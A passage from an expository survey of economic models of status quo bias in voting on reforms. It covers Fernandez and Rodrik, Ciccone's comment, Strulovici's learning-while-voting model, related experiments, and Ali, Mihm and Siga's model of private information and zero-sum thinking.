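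The workers with costs between 170 and 200, who are about 4% of the electorate, decide the outcome. If they had known their costs at the start, they would have voted against the cut, because they preferred their old job at the old prices to a new job at the new prices. Once the reform passes, the old prices are no longer available, so they choose between the two jobs at the new prices, and the new job is better. After moving, they have a reason to defend a reform they would have opposed.

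Uncertainty has therefore led to a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected, the opposite of what Fernandez and Rodrik predicted. The reform is also efficient because workers in sector X gain and those in sector Y gain on average.

In the 1991 model, the common cost of preparing increases the number of people who move. In the earlier example, preparation costs 0.25 and the wage gap is 1, so workers who knew their personal costs would move only if those costs were below 0.75. Uncertain workers pay for preparation before they learn their personal costs, so they then move whenever those costs are below 1. This gives another 12.5% of sector Y a reason to keep the reform. Ciccone proved that a lasting reform of this kind is possible even when preparing costs nothing, as in the version above.

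The result depends on what workers expect. Suppose everyone in sector Y believes voters will repeal the cut after one year. Moving is then worthwhile only for those with costs below 100, and a worker who does not know her cost expects an income of about 109, less than the 115 she needs. The cut fails by 75% to 25%. The belief is also self-confirming. If someone introduced the cut anyway, so few people would move that sector X would have only 39% of the workers at the second vote, and the majority would repeal it. Ciccone noted that the trade model can have several equilibria for this reason. The same proposal may pass and last, or fail at the first vote, depending on whether people expect it to last.

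Coate and Morris had already argued in *Policy Persistence* (a 1995 working paper, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) that people who adapt to a policy come to defend it. In their model, a firm chooses between two sectors and can pay a politician to favor one of them. Suppose the firm would earn 10 in the export sector and 14 in a sector protected by a tariff, and each move costs 2. While the firm is in the export sector, the tariff is worth 14 − 2 − 10 = 2 to it. Once the firm has moved, losing the tariff would leave it with 10 − 2 = 8 after it moved back, so the tariff is worth 14 − 8 = 6. The firm may now be willing to pay the politician enough to keep the tariff, even if it would not have paid enough to introduce it.

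None of this requires uncertainty. The policy in Coate and Morris's model costs citizens more than the firm gains from it, so adaptation can make harmful policies persist as well as efficient ones. In the draft, Ciccone pointed out that a politician also makes the decision in their model, whereas workers vote in the trade model.

Evidence from American referendums gives this mechanism little support. *How long do policy changes matter* (Freitas-Groff 2023) describes a study of more than 800 state policies that narrowly passed or failed since 1900. Passing a policy made it over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force decades later, but Freitas-Groff found no evidence that policies build up their own support. The best-fitting explanation was that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. However, the study covers many kinds of policy, and few may require people to do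 anything as costly as changing industries.

### What the published comment added

In the 2001 draft, Ciccone presented the argument about adaptation as applying to any type of reform. In the more cautious published comment, Ciccone wrote that the condition Fernandez and Rodrik need holds in some cases but not in others, and added a second trade model in which it holds.

In this model, moving between sectors is free, but workers in sector Y differ in how productive they would be in sector X. They can learn their productivity there only by working in sector X for one period. Suppose that 45% of workers are in sector X and 55% in sector Y, and that everyone earns 100. A tariff cut raises the wage of a fully productive worker in sector X to 200 and raises the cost of living by 23%. Of the workers in sector Y, 30% would be fully productive in sector X, and the other 70% would be only 35% as productive.

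If these workers know their productivity, the 30% know they will gain, and the cut passes with 61.5% of the vote. If they don't, each expects to earn 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 70 = 109 by moving, which is worth less than her old wage at the old prices. In the second year, she could stay in sector X or go back, depending on what she had learned, but that option doesn't make up for the expected loss in the first year. The cut therefore fails by 55% to 45%, even though it is efficient and a majority would have wanted to keep it.

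The opposite result, in which uncertainty creates a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected, cannot occur in this model. A worker who tries sector X and turns out to be unproductive there returns to sector Y at no cost and votes to repeal the cut. No one has paid to move, which would have given them a new reason to defend the cut, so the second vote has the effect that Fernandez and Rodrik expected. Ciccone's objection therefore depends on workers paying a cost they cannot recover.

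In this second model, uncertainty makes lasting reform less likely, but Ciccone still argued that it ensures any reform that passes is beneficial. Informed workers may pass a cut that is ruinous for those who have to stay in sector Y, while uncertain workers approve a cut only if it raises total welfare.

The *American Economic Review* printed Ciccone's comment in June 2004 without a reply from Fernandez and Rodrik, although two other comments in the same issue were each followed by one. Later authors looked for a bias that does not depend on repeal. *Political Risk Aversion* (Valderrama 2009) models a firm owned by its employees, who vote first on whether to adopt a more productive technology, a decision they cannot reverse, and then on how to share the earnings. The majority knows that it can take part of the minority's earnings if the firm keeps the old technology. Nobody knows which employees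 will be productive under the new one, so members of the present majority could end up in the minority. They reject the new technology to protect their voting power, even though they are risk neutral.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Fernandez and Rodrik wrote that there is a bias toward the status quo, and hence against efficient reforms, "whenever" some of the winners and losers cannot be identified beforehand. This could mean that uncertainty leaves fewer reforms in force, that it leaves fewer efficient reforms in force, or that voters can reverse a vote for a reform but not a vote against it. One of these claims can be true when another is false, as the table shows for reforms in force after the second vote.

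| Setting | Uncertainty leaves fewer reforms | Uncertainty leaves fewer efficient reforms | Voters may undo a yes but never a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows their type | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1991 examples, with known winners | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1991 trade model | Not always | Not always | Yes |
| Ciccone's model with free movement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ciccone's criticism therefore refutes the general claim, since neither of the first two meanings holds in every setting. It does not refute the narrower claim that voters can reject an efficient reform that most of them would later have supported. It also shows that we should expect a lasting bias against efficient reforms when some people know they will gain from a reform and the others do not come to depend on it by adapting to it.

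The claim that voters can reverse a vote for reform but not a vote against it holds in all four settings, but it is the weakest claim. In a footnote to the 2001 draft, Ciccone considered whether this was all that Fernandez and Rodrik had meant. If so, he argued, uncertainty would count as a bias toward the status quo even if reforms lasted in 99% of cases with uncertainty and in only 1% without it. The claim describes what can happen after each result but does not cover how often voters approve a reform in the first place.

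It also fits actual referendums poorly. In Freitas-Groff's data, just under 40% of the policies that narrowly failed were in force 100 years later, while just over 20% of those that narrowly passed were not, so voters and legislatures had reversed narrow defeats about twice as often as narrow victories. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, found a similar pattern in local votes on land conservation. Towns where a first referendum narrowly failed later passed about 0.28 more referendums than towns where it narrowly passed.

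The two-period model leaves out several reasons real voters have to change their minds. The electorate changes, campaigners revise their proposals, and people can watch what happens in a neighboring state that has adopted the policy. In the model, a no vote is final only because voters cannot learn their types without trying the reform themselves.

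## Learning one's type while the reform is being tried

In the two-period model of 1991, everyone learns between the two votes whether they have won or lost. After a real reform, people find out at different times. One exporter may win a foreign contract in the first month, while another waits three years to learn whether it will get one. Meanwhile, voters have to keep deciding whether to continue the reform, and each person who finds out changes the balance of votes for everyone else.

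*Learning While Voting* (Strulovici, 2010) models voters who learn whether they gain from a reform while it is being tried. In the model, a majority of uncertain voters gives up on the reform sooner than any of them would if she could decide alone, and sooner than would be best for the group.

### Waiting for good news

Strulovici gives the example of a community that pools its earnings and has to decide every month whether to let members work for themselves instead. Some members have a talent that would pay off if they worked for themselves, but nobody knows which members these are.

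Suppose the community has three members. Pooling is the status quo and pays each member *s* per unit of time. Under the reform, a winner earns *g* on average, which is more than *s*, and a loser earns nothing. A winner's earnings arrive as separate payments at random times, with an average of λ (lambda) payments per unit of time. The first payment proves that the member is a winner, and the others can see it. A loser never gets proof that she is one, but the longer a member goes without a payment, the less likely she is to be a winner.

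The members' types are independent, so members learn nothing about their own talent from one another's payments. They vote by majority at every moment. If they go back to pooling, they stop learning, so they have no reason to try the reform again.

In one of Strulovici's numerical examples, *s* = 1, *g* = 10, λ = 10 and the discount rate *r* = 1. If the unit of time is ten years, a winner receives about one payment a year, each worth as much as ten years of pooling, and members discount the future at about 10% a year.

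Until a payment arrives, an uncertain member's chance of being a winner, *p*, falls at the rate λ*p*(1 − *p*). A member who starts at 50% has a 27% chance after one year, 12% after two and 5% after three.

### When one person would give up

A short-sighted person deciding alone would compare what she expects to earn now, *pg*, with the *s* she would get from pooling. She would give up when *p* fell to *s*/*g*, which is 0.10 in the example. If *p* starts at 0.50, it falls to that level after 2.2 years without a payment.

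A person who looks ahead keeps trying for longer, because if she turns out to be a winner she can stay with the reform for good. Her cut-off is

μ*s* / (μ*g* + *g* − *s*), where μ = *r*/λ.

The ratio μ is small when people are patient or learn quickly. Here it is 0.1, which makes the cut-off 0.01, and she reaches it after 4.6 years. At that point she expects to earn 0.1 under the reform instead of 1, so trying it costs her 0.9 per unit of time. A payment arrives at a rate of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and would raise the value of her future from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, so the chance of it is worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. The cost equals the benefit, so she would stop if the payment took any longer to arrive.

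### Why a group gives up sooner

A member who shares the decision with two others can't be sure of keeping the reform if it benefits her or of ending it if it harms her. Strulovici calls the first risk winner frustration and the second the loser trap.

*Winner frustration* is the risk that a member turns out to win but the others end the reform. If she is the first of the three to receive a payment, the other two still have a majority, and they will go back to pooling if neither receives a payment soon enough. The *loser trap* is the risk that winners form a majority and impose the reform on those who turn out to lose. Once two members have received payments, they will keep the reform forever, and the third will earn nothing unless she has talent too.

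Strulovici measures both risks against what the member would do if she alone decided. The loser trap is her expected loss from the group keeping a reform she would have ended, and winner frustration is her expected loss from the group having ended a reform she would have kept. Together, these losses equal the difference between the value to her of deciding alone and the value of sharing the decision.

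Both risks make trying the reform less attractive, so uncertain members stop at a *p* above 0.01. They still stop later than short-sighted people would, because winning keeps some of its value. Solving the model for three members gives the cut-offs below, with the time needed to reach them from a starting belief of 50%.

| Who decides | No known winner | One known winner | Two known winners |
|---|---|---|---|
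| An uncertain member, alone | 1.0% (4.6 years) | 1.0% (4.6 years) | 1.0% (4.6 years) |
| Three members by majority | 3.7% (3.3 years) | 1.1% (4.5 years) | Never stop |
| Three short-sighted members by majority | 10% (2.2 years) | 10% (2.2 years) | Never stop |
| A planner who wants the largest total | 1.2% (4.4 years) | Never stops | Never stops |

### How one member's success encourages the others

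In the second row of the table, the first winner's success leads the other two to keep trying for more than a year longer, even though they learn nothing about themselves from her payment and it brings the winners within one vote of a majority.

Strulovici explains it by asking why anyone votes for the reform when *p* is below 10%. At that point an uncertain member expects to earn less than she would from pooling, so she can only be hoping to become a winner and enjoy the reform later. If the others responded to a new winner by giving up earlier, they would end the reform the moment she won. Winning would then be worth almost nothing to her, and she would have no reason to keep trying. So a new winner must make the others more willing to continue. The new winner's vote makes it likelier that the next winner will be able to keep the reform.

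When *p* has fallen to 3.7% and there is no known winner, the future is worth 1 to each member, the same as pooling forever. If one member received a payment, the future's value to each of the other two would rise to about 1.12. If a second member then received one, its value to the third would drop to 0.37, because the winners would have a majority and she would have a 3.7% chance of earning 10.

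In a larger group, each new winner is good news for the uncertain voters until the winners are one short of a majority. The next winner completes the majority and is bad news, because the uncertain voters can no longer stop the reform later. This is true even if they are still optimistic and would have continued the reform anyway.

### Large groups and fast learning

The more people share the decision, the less each of them can do with what she learns. If winners are one vote short of a majority in a group of 101, there are 51 uncertain voters, and each knows that the next payment is 50 times as likely to go to one of the others as to her. The same numbers as before give these cut-offs when winners are one short of a majority:

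| Number of voters | Uncertain voters stop when *p* falls to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 17 | 2.5% |
| 101 | 8.2% |
| 1,001 | 9.8% |

As the electorate grows, the cut-off approaches the short-sighted 10%, and Strulovici proved that this holds for any number of known winners. A very large electorate votes as if learning had no value, even though each voter is looking ahead.

Adding voters can have the opposite effect in small groups that are still several winners short of a majority. Strulovici found that when five more winners are needed, the cut-off falls as the group grows from 9 to 17 voters. A larger group has more potential winners, so winner frustration is less likely.

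Faster learning doesn't remove the problem. Someone who decides alone will try almost anything if she can find out almost immediately whether it suits her, and her cut-off falls to zero as λ rises. With winners one short of a majority in a group of *N*, the cut-off instead approaches

[(*N* + 1)*s*/*g* − 2] / (*N* − 1)

whenever *N* is more than 2*g*/*s* − 1, and zero otherwise. If winners earn three times as much as under the status quo, it is 0.20 for 11 voters and 0.32 for 101. The short-sighted cut-off is 0.33.

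The figure for 11 voters follows from the case where five are known winners and six are uncertain. Each uncertain voter has a one in six chance of receiving the next payment, in which case she gains 3 − 1 = 2. Otherwise the payment goes to somebody else, who gives the winners their majority. The uncertain voter then has to live with the reform, and her expected income is 3*p* instead of 1. At *p* = 0.20 this is a loss of 0.4, so the expected gain, 1/6 × 2, equals the expected loss, 5/6 × 0.4. With any lower chance of winning, she would prefer not to find out, however quickly the news would come. Only the loser trap matters here, since the next winner is sure to be able to keep the reform. Strulovici compares the 1991 model to this case, with very fast learning and a very large population.

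### Too little experimentation

In the group of 11, the five known winners earn a total of 15 under the reform, while all 11 voters would earn a total of 11 under the status quo. Keeping the reform would therefore give the larger total even if the six uncertain voters all turned out to be losers. Those six still end the reform once their chance of winning falls to 20%.

Strulovici proved that in this model a majority never tries a reform for longer than would maximize voters' total payoff, and that it may stop too soon for two reasons. Voters who are still uncertain ignore what the known winners would lose if the reform ended. They also benefit less from learning than a planner would because, unlike a planner, they cannot always act on what they learn.

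The result depends on how voters learn their type. If the reform instead gives everyone steady benefits and losers discover their type through occasional disasters, voters who have not had a disaster grow more optimistic over time. They may then keep the reform for too long, because they ignore the known losers. Fear of the loser trap can still stop them from starting it.

### Choosing the number of votes required

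If majority rule causes the problem, another voting threshold might work better. Requiring unanimity to continue would remove the loser trap, because any voter could stop the reform, but it would make winner frustration as severe as possible. Requiring unanimity to stop would do the reverse.

Suppose one member of the three-member community is a known winner. Under majority rule, the other two continue until *p* falls to 1.1%. If continuing required all three votes, they would stop at 5.2% or higher, because a second winner would still need the third member's consent and winning would therefore be worth much less.

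Strulovici showed that no fixed voting threshold is always better than another. In the simplest case, everyone learns their type as soon as the group tries the reform. In a group of nine where winners earn 3 and everyone earns 1 under the status quo, the reform is worth keeping if there are at least three winners, so the best threshold is three votes. If winners earn only 1.5, the reform is worth keeping only if there are at least six, so the best threshold is six. A constitution can't set a different threshold for each reform unless people agree beforehand on how much the winners will gain.

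A threshold that rises over time can produce the best total. Suppose again that there are nine voters, winners earn 3, learning and discounting work as before, and the starting belief is 50%. The best schedule is as follows.

| Time since the reform began | Votes needed to continue |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 years | None |
| 1.6 to 2.1 years | 1 |
| 2.1 to 3.1 years | 2 |
| After 3.1 years | 3 |

Early on, a lack of known winners means little, because most winners have not had time to learn that they gain. After three years most of them have, and if fewer than three are known by then, the reform probably isn't worth keeping. Under majority rule, by contrast, the five uncertain voters would end the reform after about a year and a half even if there were four known winners. The schedule depends only on the date, so nobody has to count winners or verify their earnings.

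The voters would agree to this schedule at the start, when they are all alike and the best total also gives each of them the highest expected income. But they would have to bind themselves to it. Strulovici considered a procedure in which each vote also sets the date and threshold of the next, and showed that it can fail to produce the best total. By the second vote, some people know they have won, and those who don't will choose a threshold that suits themselves. In practice, winners may also grow richer and lobby harder, which would make the reform easier to keep over time when it should become harder.

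A promise to keep the reform for a fixed number of years is a cruder commitment. Like the two-year tariff cut described earlier, it can persuade optimistic voters to start, but it also prevents them from acting on what they learn. If the promise were to keep the reform forever, learning would have no value.

### When trying a reform is worse than choosing blindly

In the model with only good news, learning always has some value to uncertain voters. They may try a reform even if they expect to earn less from it than under the status quo, and they never reject one if they expect to earn more. This is no longer guaranteed if both winners and losers can find out their types.

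Suppose three people vote by majority on a reform that would give winners 0.1 and losers −1, compared with zero under the status quo, and each learns only slowly which she is. If one learns that she is a loser, she will always vote to stop, so the reform needs the votes of both others. Each of them can then keep trying it without the risk that it will be imposed on her. If the first person instead learns that she is a winner, one more winner would be enough to impose the reform on the third person, so the two who are still uncertain vote to stop sooner.

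Each voter can foresee that the group will tend to carry on if she loses and stop if she wins. In Strulovici's calculation, the reform has a positive expected value for anyone whose chance of winning exceeds 90.91%, but the three voters reject it unless their chance exceeds 90.95%. The difference is tiny, and Strulovici chose the numbers to show that it can exist. It would disappear if the reform required unanimity, because no voter could be forced to continue after losing.

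### When voters can learn by waiting

Voters in Strulovici's model learn only by trying the reform, but people can sometimes learn in other ways, for instance by watching a neighboring country that has adopted the euro. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, studied voters who can adopt a project now or wait until they know more.

Their model has two periods. In the first, each voter knows whether the project would benefit her then but not whether it would benefit her in the second. If the group adopts the project, it can't reverse the decision. If it waits, all voters learn their second-period type and vote again.

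A higher voting threshold can make people more willing to adopt a good project immediately. For example, three voters might face a project that each year brings a winner $850 and costs a loser $150, where each voter is equally likely to be a winner or a loser next year. If the project is adopted now, someone who loses this year gives up $150 and expects to gain $350 next year, for a total of $200. Under majority rule, she would expect $300 from waiting, because the project will probably pass next year if she benefits from it. She therefore votes to wait, and if two of the three are losers this year, the project fails. Under a unanimity rule, the project would pass next year only if all three were winners, so waiting would be worth only $106 and all three would vote to adopt it now.

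For a bad project, where losers lose much more than winners gain, a higher threshold makes voters more cautious. They have less reason to fear that others will impose the project on them later, so they can wait more safely.

In Messner and Polborn's model, simple majority rule is best when voters can't wait and projects of all kinds are equally likely. If voters can wait, it becomes the worst rule, and the best threshold lies between 7/11 (about 64%) and 2/3 of the votes. Even if adopted projects can be undone at no cost up to half the time, a supermajority is still best in a group of at least 31 voters, with a threshold between 64% and 75%.

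The option to wait never hurts a single investor, but it can hurt a group of voters because it gives bad projects a second chance to pass. Messner and Polborn found that a group of more than five voters does better on average if it must decide once and for all than if it can wait, even when the group that can wait uses the best voting threshold.

Messner and Polborn point out that their model has no status quo bias of the kind Fernandez and Rodrik described in 1991, because voters can't repeal what they have adopted. Their case for supermajorities therefore doesn't apply to reforms that people can understand only by living under them. A stricter rule may lead uncertain voters to give up on such reforms sooner, as the example of the three-member community showed.

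### When good news about others lowers support

The encouraging effect of other people's success depends on the assumption that types are independent. If everyone knows how many people will win, each new winner leaves fewer winning places for those who are still uncertain, so their odds get worse. Van Wijnbergen and Willems (2016) used this in *Learning Dynamics and Support for Economic Reforms* to explain why governments lose support for reforms that are going well.

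In their basic model, winners gain as much as losers lose. Let γ be the share of voters who will win, β the share already known to lose and α the share already known to win. The uncertain voters turn against the reform when α reaches

α* = 2γ + β − 1.

Suppose that 60% of voters will win and that 5% already know they will lose. At first the other 95% support the reform. As it proceeds, some of them learn that they have won. Once 25% of all voters know this, the remaining 70% consist of 35% who will win and 35% who will lose, so each uncertain voter expects to gain nothing. Support drops at once from 95% to 25%, and the reform stops, although a majority favored it at the start and a majority would have favored it once it was complete. The odds change in the same way as in the town, where the road passed with 27 known winners and failed with 29, but here voters learn that they have won because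 the reform is under way.

If at least 72.5% of voters were going to win, the government could identify enough winners to form a majority before the others changed their minds, and the reform would survive. Identifying losers first would also help, because it would improve the remaining voters' odds of winning.

This conflicts with the usual advice to begin with the firms or regions most likely to succeed. That advice makes sense if people are unsure how many will win overall, because early successes can raise their estimate. But if voters suspect that the government has picked the best firms to privatize first, they learn little about the rest from those successes, and the drop in the remaining voters' odds of winning outweighs any encouragement.

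Van Wijnbergen and Willems cite Slovakia, where Prime Minister Mikuláš Dzurinda lost the 2006 election even though growth had reached 6.3% and unemployment had fallen from about 20% to 10.6% in four years. They contrast this with China, where success in the Special Economic Zones of the 1980s increased support for further reform. They argue that reforming one region after another avoids the problem, because success in one region doesn't reduce the number of people who can gain in the next. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because voters remove governments for many reasons and nobody measured whether Slovaks who were still unsure if they would gain had become more pessimistic.

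The effect of a neighbor's success therefore depends on what it implies about one's own odds of gaining. If types are independent, as Strulovici assumes, the success matters only because it changes the votes, and that change is encouraging until winners are one short of a majority. If the number of winners is fixed, the success also lowers one's own odds, which counts against the reform. If people's types tend to match, it raises those odds, and Strulovici found that groups then try reforms for longer.

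### Losing influence over later votes

The loser trap can arise without a later vote on the reform itself. In Laura Valderrama's model of an employee-owned firm, outlined earlier, the present majority fears losing the later vote on how to share the earnings. Valderrama calls this political risk aversion.

Suppose 40 of 100 employees produce $100 each with the old technology and the other 60 produce nothing. The productive employees could earn $60 elsewhere, so the majority can take up to $40 from each without driving them away, which gives each unproductive employee about $27. A new technology would keep all 40 productive and make 15 of the other 60 productive as well, but nobody knows which 15. Total output would rise from $4,000 to $5,500. But the productive employees would then be the majority, and they would vote to keep what they produce. Each of the 60 would have a one-in-four chance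 of $100, worth $25 on average, which is less than the $27 they get now, so they vote against the technology and it loses by 60 to 40.

If all 60 were to succeed or fail together, they would instead vote for the new technology. Each would have the same one-in-four chance of earning $100. If the technology failed, they would still be the majority and collect their $27, so the technology would be worth about $45 to each of them. Valderrama concludes that aggregate uncertainty of this kind does no harm. Uncertainty blocks the technology only when it could split the present majority and leave some of its members outvoted.

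The firm may also escape the problem by selling itself to outside investors before choosing a technology. Each employee receives a share of the sale price whatever her type turns out to be, so she is partly insured against losing. Valderrama shows that the majority will agree to sell if the new technology is productive enough.

### Two laboratory tests

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2020), in *Collective experimentation*, tested whether groups give up on a reform too early and whether a different voting rule would help. They recruited 96 students at George Mason University, who played 15 rounds in groups of three, with new groups each round. A risky project paid winners 500 tokens and losers 50, while the safe alternative paid everyone 350. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

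Each student had a 50% chance of being a winner. If the group started the project, each winner had a 50% chance of receiving a signal that proved it, and winners who received none had a second chance at the next stage. Half of the students voted by majority on whether to start the project, whether to continue it after the first signals, and whether to adopt it for good after the second. The other half did not vote on whether to continue, so any project they started went on to the final vote.

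In theory, groups with a middle vote should stop if exactly one member has received a signal. Each of the other two then has a one-in-six chance of receiving a signal next and gaining 150 tokens. But if only the other one receives it, the two winners will adopt the project and she can expect to lose 210. She therefore expects to lose about 4 tokens by continuing. If nobody has received a signal, each member expects to gain about 3 by continuing, so the group should continue.

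Freer and colleagues present this as the bias that Strulovici identified, but in Strulovici's model the first winner encourages the others. The difference arises because Strulovici's winners appear one at a time, so a group must pass through the stage where one more winner would create a majority. In the experiment, two or three members can receive signals together and skip that stage, so a group that would stop with one winner can still have reason to continue with none.

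In theory, groups should always have stopped after one early signal and never after none. In the experiment, they stopped in 33% of cases after one signal and in 41% after none. In the final vote, about a quarter of the students who had received no signal also mistakenly voted to adopt the project, although they had only a 20% chance of being a winner and could expect 140 tokens with the project, compared with 350 without it.

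Removing the middle vote should have raised earnings, but these mistakes meant that it lowered them. It did save good projects. When at least two members had received signals by the end, groups without the middle vote adopted the project 94% of the time, compared with 75% for groups with it. But when only one member had received a signal, groups without the middle vote adopted the project 36% of the time, compared with 22% for groups with it. Groups without the middle vote lost an average of about 14 tokens relative to always choosing the safe alternative, while groups with it lost about 3. In the last five rounds, groups with the middle vote gained about 8 tokens and groups without it lost about 1.

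Majority rule did better because it gave groups an extra chance to drop a project they might later adopt by mistake. Freer and colleagues attribute the mistakes to overoptimism, since risk aversion would have made students more cautious. They estimated that students chose their best response about 77% of the time. Even without overoptimism, removing the middle vote would have helped only if that figure had been at least 80%.

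The experiment is a better test of the two voting rules than of the loser trap. A student who voted the wrong way in the middle stage lost only 3 or 4 tokens on average, or about 20 cents, so students had little reason to work out the right answer. And since other students might make mistakes in the final vote, stopping early was often sensible even when continuing was optimal in theory.

Hudja, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, stayed closer to Strulovici's model by letting groups decide in continuous time. Hudja analyzed the cases where both groups and people deciding alone should eventually have given up. Groups stopped earlier than individuals and earlier than would have maximized their total payoff, and they waited longer before stopping as more winners appeared. All three results agree with the model, and the last supports its prediction that one person's success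 encourages the rest.

But people stopped earlier than the model predicts whether they decided in groups or alone, so sharing the decision can't be the reason. Further treatments suggested that mistakes in updating beliefs and risk aversion were unlikely to explain it either. Hudja's participants gave up too soon, while those of Freer and colleagues adopted too many bad projects, so the experiments don't show whether people are generally too cautious or too hopeful. In both studies, the exact cut-offs predicted behaviour poorly.

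## Fear of what other voters know: the model of Ali, Mihm and Siga

In the models so far, people can see who has learned that they will gain. The whole town knows whose shops stand beside the planned junction, and Strulovici's voters see one another's payments arrive. Ali, Mihm and Siga study voters who learn about their own prospects in private, so nobody knows what the others know. They show that such voters may reject a reform even though each expects to gain from it and very likely nobody has learned anything. Voters then behave as if one person's gain must be another's loss, which is called "zero-sum thinking".

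### A vote among three people

Ann, Bella and Carol vote by majority rule on a reform. Two of them will gain 2 each and the third will lose 3, and each is equally likely to be the loser. Everyone gets zero under the status quo. Each voter's expected gain from the reform is 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3, so if all three knew that nobody had any further information, they would pass it unanimously. If all three knew who would gain and who would lose, it would pass by two votes to one.

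Suppose instead that before the vote each of them has a probability λ of privately learning her own payoff. (In Strulovici's model λ was the rate at which payments arrive.) A voter who learns her payoff votes yes if she will gain and no if she will lose. Suppose also that a voter who learns nothing votes no. If Ann learns nothing and expects the other two to vote this way, her best choice is also to vote no.

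Ann's vote matters only if Bella and Carol split, which makes her the *pivotal voter*. In that case, one of them voted yes, and only an informed winner does that, so one of the two winning places is taken. The other may be an informed loser, but if λ is small, she almost certainly knows as little as Ann. She and Ann are then about equally likely to have the remaining winning place. Ann's chance of winning therefore drops from 2/3 to about 1/2, and at those odds she expects to lose 0.5 from the reform.

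The exact figure depends on how often Bella and Carol split in each case. If Ann is the loser, the other two are both winners, and they split when exactly one of them is informed, which has probability 2λ(1 − λ). If Bella is the loser, she votes no whether or not she knows it, so they split whenever Carol is informed, with probability λ. The same is true if Carol is the loser. When Ann is pivotal, her chance of being a winner is therefore

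(λ + λ) / [λ + λ + 2λ(1 − λ)] = 1 / (2 − λ).

She needs at least a 3/5 chance of gaining to break even, but her chance is 1/(2 − λ), which is below 3/5 whenever λ is below 1/3. With λ = 0.1, her chance is about 53%, and she expects to lose 0.37 if her yes vote decides the result.

All three voters can reason in the same way, so none has a reason to change her vote. The reform passes only if both winners are informed, which has a 1% chance of happening when λ = 0.1. There is a 73% chance that nobody has learned anything, in which case all three reject the reform even though the original odds, which are all they have to go on, favor it.

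### Why a small chance of private knowledge matters

If Ann knew that the others were uncertain, she would learn nothing from their votes. She would vote yes because her expected gain of 1/3 is greater than zero. But if there is any chance that someone is informed, and the uncertain voters vote no, a yes vote can come only from someone who knows she will gain.

Probably nobody is informed, but in that case the other two both vote no and Ann's vote changes nothing. She therefore loses nothing by ignoring that case and basing her decision on the unlikely one, in which somebody knows more than she does. When all three voters do this, they reject the reform in the likely case that nobody is informed. Ali and colleagues compare the logic to the market for used cars, where a buyer is wary because the seller, who knows the car, is willing to sell it.

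Making all the information public would usually save the reform, because voters would usually see that nobody knew anything. But if they saw that only Bella had learned she would win, Ann and Carol would each expect to lose 0.5 and would outvote her. This is the Fernandez–Rodrik result, with Bella as the known winner. When information is private, Ann and Carol vote as if they were in that situation, even though they probably aren't, because it is the one in which their votes are most likely to affect the outcome.

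### When good news for others is bad news

The example fixes the number of winners, so another person's good news can only reduce Ann's odds of winning. If voters are also unsure how many people will win, that news may instead suggest that the reform benefits almost everyone. Ali and colleagues needed a way to tell which effect is stronger.

Ali, Mihm and Siga first define *scarce information*. Suppose each voter receives some news about the reform but keeps it only with probability λ, independently of the others. Information is scarce when λ is close to zero. A policy "wins with scarce information" if its probability of winning approaches one as λ approaches zero.

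Suppose an uncertain voter learned that *k* of the others had received good news about the reform and nobody had received bad news. The reform is *adversely correlated* if she would then expect to lose from it for at least one *k* between 1 and the number of other yes votes that would make her pivotal. In a group of *n* voters under majority rule, that upper limit is (*n* − 1)/2. The reform is *advantageously correlated* if she would still expect to gain for every *k* in this range.

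With three voters, the only number to check is 1, and the reform in the example is adversely correlated. A little doubt about the number of winners would change this. Suppose all three voters win with probability *r*, and otherwise two win and one loses as before. If one other voter has good news, Ann's chance of winning is (1 + 2*r*)/(2 + *r*), which is above the necessary 3/5 when *r* is more than 1/7. The other voter's good news still leaves one fewer winning place for Ann, but it also makes it more likely that all three will win.

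A higher polarization ratio makes adverse correlation more likely, because a given drop in the odds then does more harm. Compensating losers can help for the same reason.

### The two theorems

In their main theorem, Ali and colleagues prove that if a reform is adversely correlated, there is an equilibrium in which it almost certainly fails when information is scarce, even though every voter expects to gain from it. If the reform is instead advantageously correlated, it almost certainly passes in every equilibrium. In an equilibrium here, no voter would do better by changing her own voting plan, and informed voters always vote for what they know is better for them.

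The first part is easiest to prove when an uncertain voter would expect to lose from the reform if just enough others had good news to make her pivotal. All the uncertain voters can then vote no, as in the three-person example.

In the harder case, a voter is discouraged to learn that a few others will win but encouraged to learn that many will. Suppose that five people vote on a reform that gives a winner 4 and costs a loser 1. There is a 4% chance that all five will win and a 96% chance that only one will. Each voter has about a 23% chance of winning and expects to gain 0.16. If she found out that one other person would win, her chance would drop to 17% and she would expect to lose 0.14. If she found out that two others would win, she would know that all five would.

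Ali and colleagues handle such cases by letting uncertain voters vote differently from one another. Here, one "sanguine" voter votes yes when uncertain and four "suspicious" voters vote no. A suspicious voter is pivotal if two others vote yes. One of these is probably the sanguine voter, who knows nothing, so only the other is an informed winner, and the suspicious voter is right to vote no. The sanguine voter is pivotal only if two suspicious voters vote yes. Both must then be informed winners, which means that everyone will win, so the sanguine voter is right to vote yes. If nobody is informed, the reform fails by four votes to one.

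For the second part of the theorem, Ali and colleagues show that when information is scarce, a pivotal voter's expected payoff from the reform is roughly a weighted average of what she would expect if none of the others had good news, if one had, and so on, up to the number that makes her pivotal. With advantageous correlation, every term in the average is positive, so she has no reason to vote no, however the others vote.

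Their second theorem shows that, whatever the correlation, there is an equilibrium in which the reform almost certainly passes when information is scarce. In the three-person example, if uncertain voters vote yes, only an informed loser votes no. If Bella and Carol split, the one who voted no must be the only loser, so Ann knows that she is a winner and votes yes too. At most one person votes no, so the reform always passes. The same three people, with the same information, may therefore reject the reform 99% of the time or pass it every time, depending on how they expect one another to vote.

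### Large electorates

This problem can arise with the road from the earlier sections even if the town has no known winners. With 100 voters, an uncertain resident decides the result only if exactly 50 others vote yes. If uncertain residents vote no, those 50 must all be informed winners. If nobody else is informed, she is one of 50 uncertain residents, of whom 10 would gain and 40 would lose. Her chance of gaining is then 20% instead of 60%, and she expects to lose $220.

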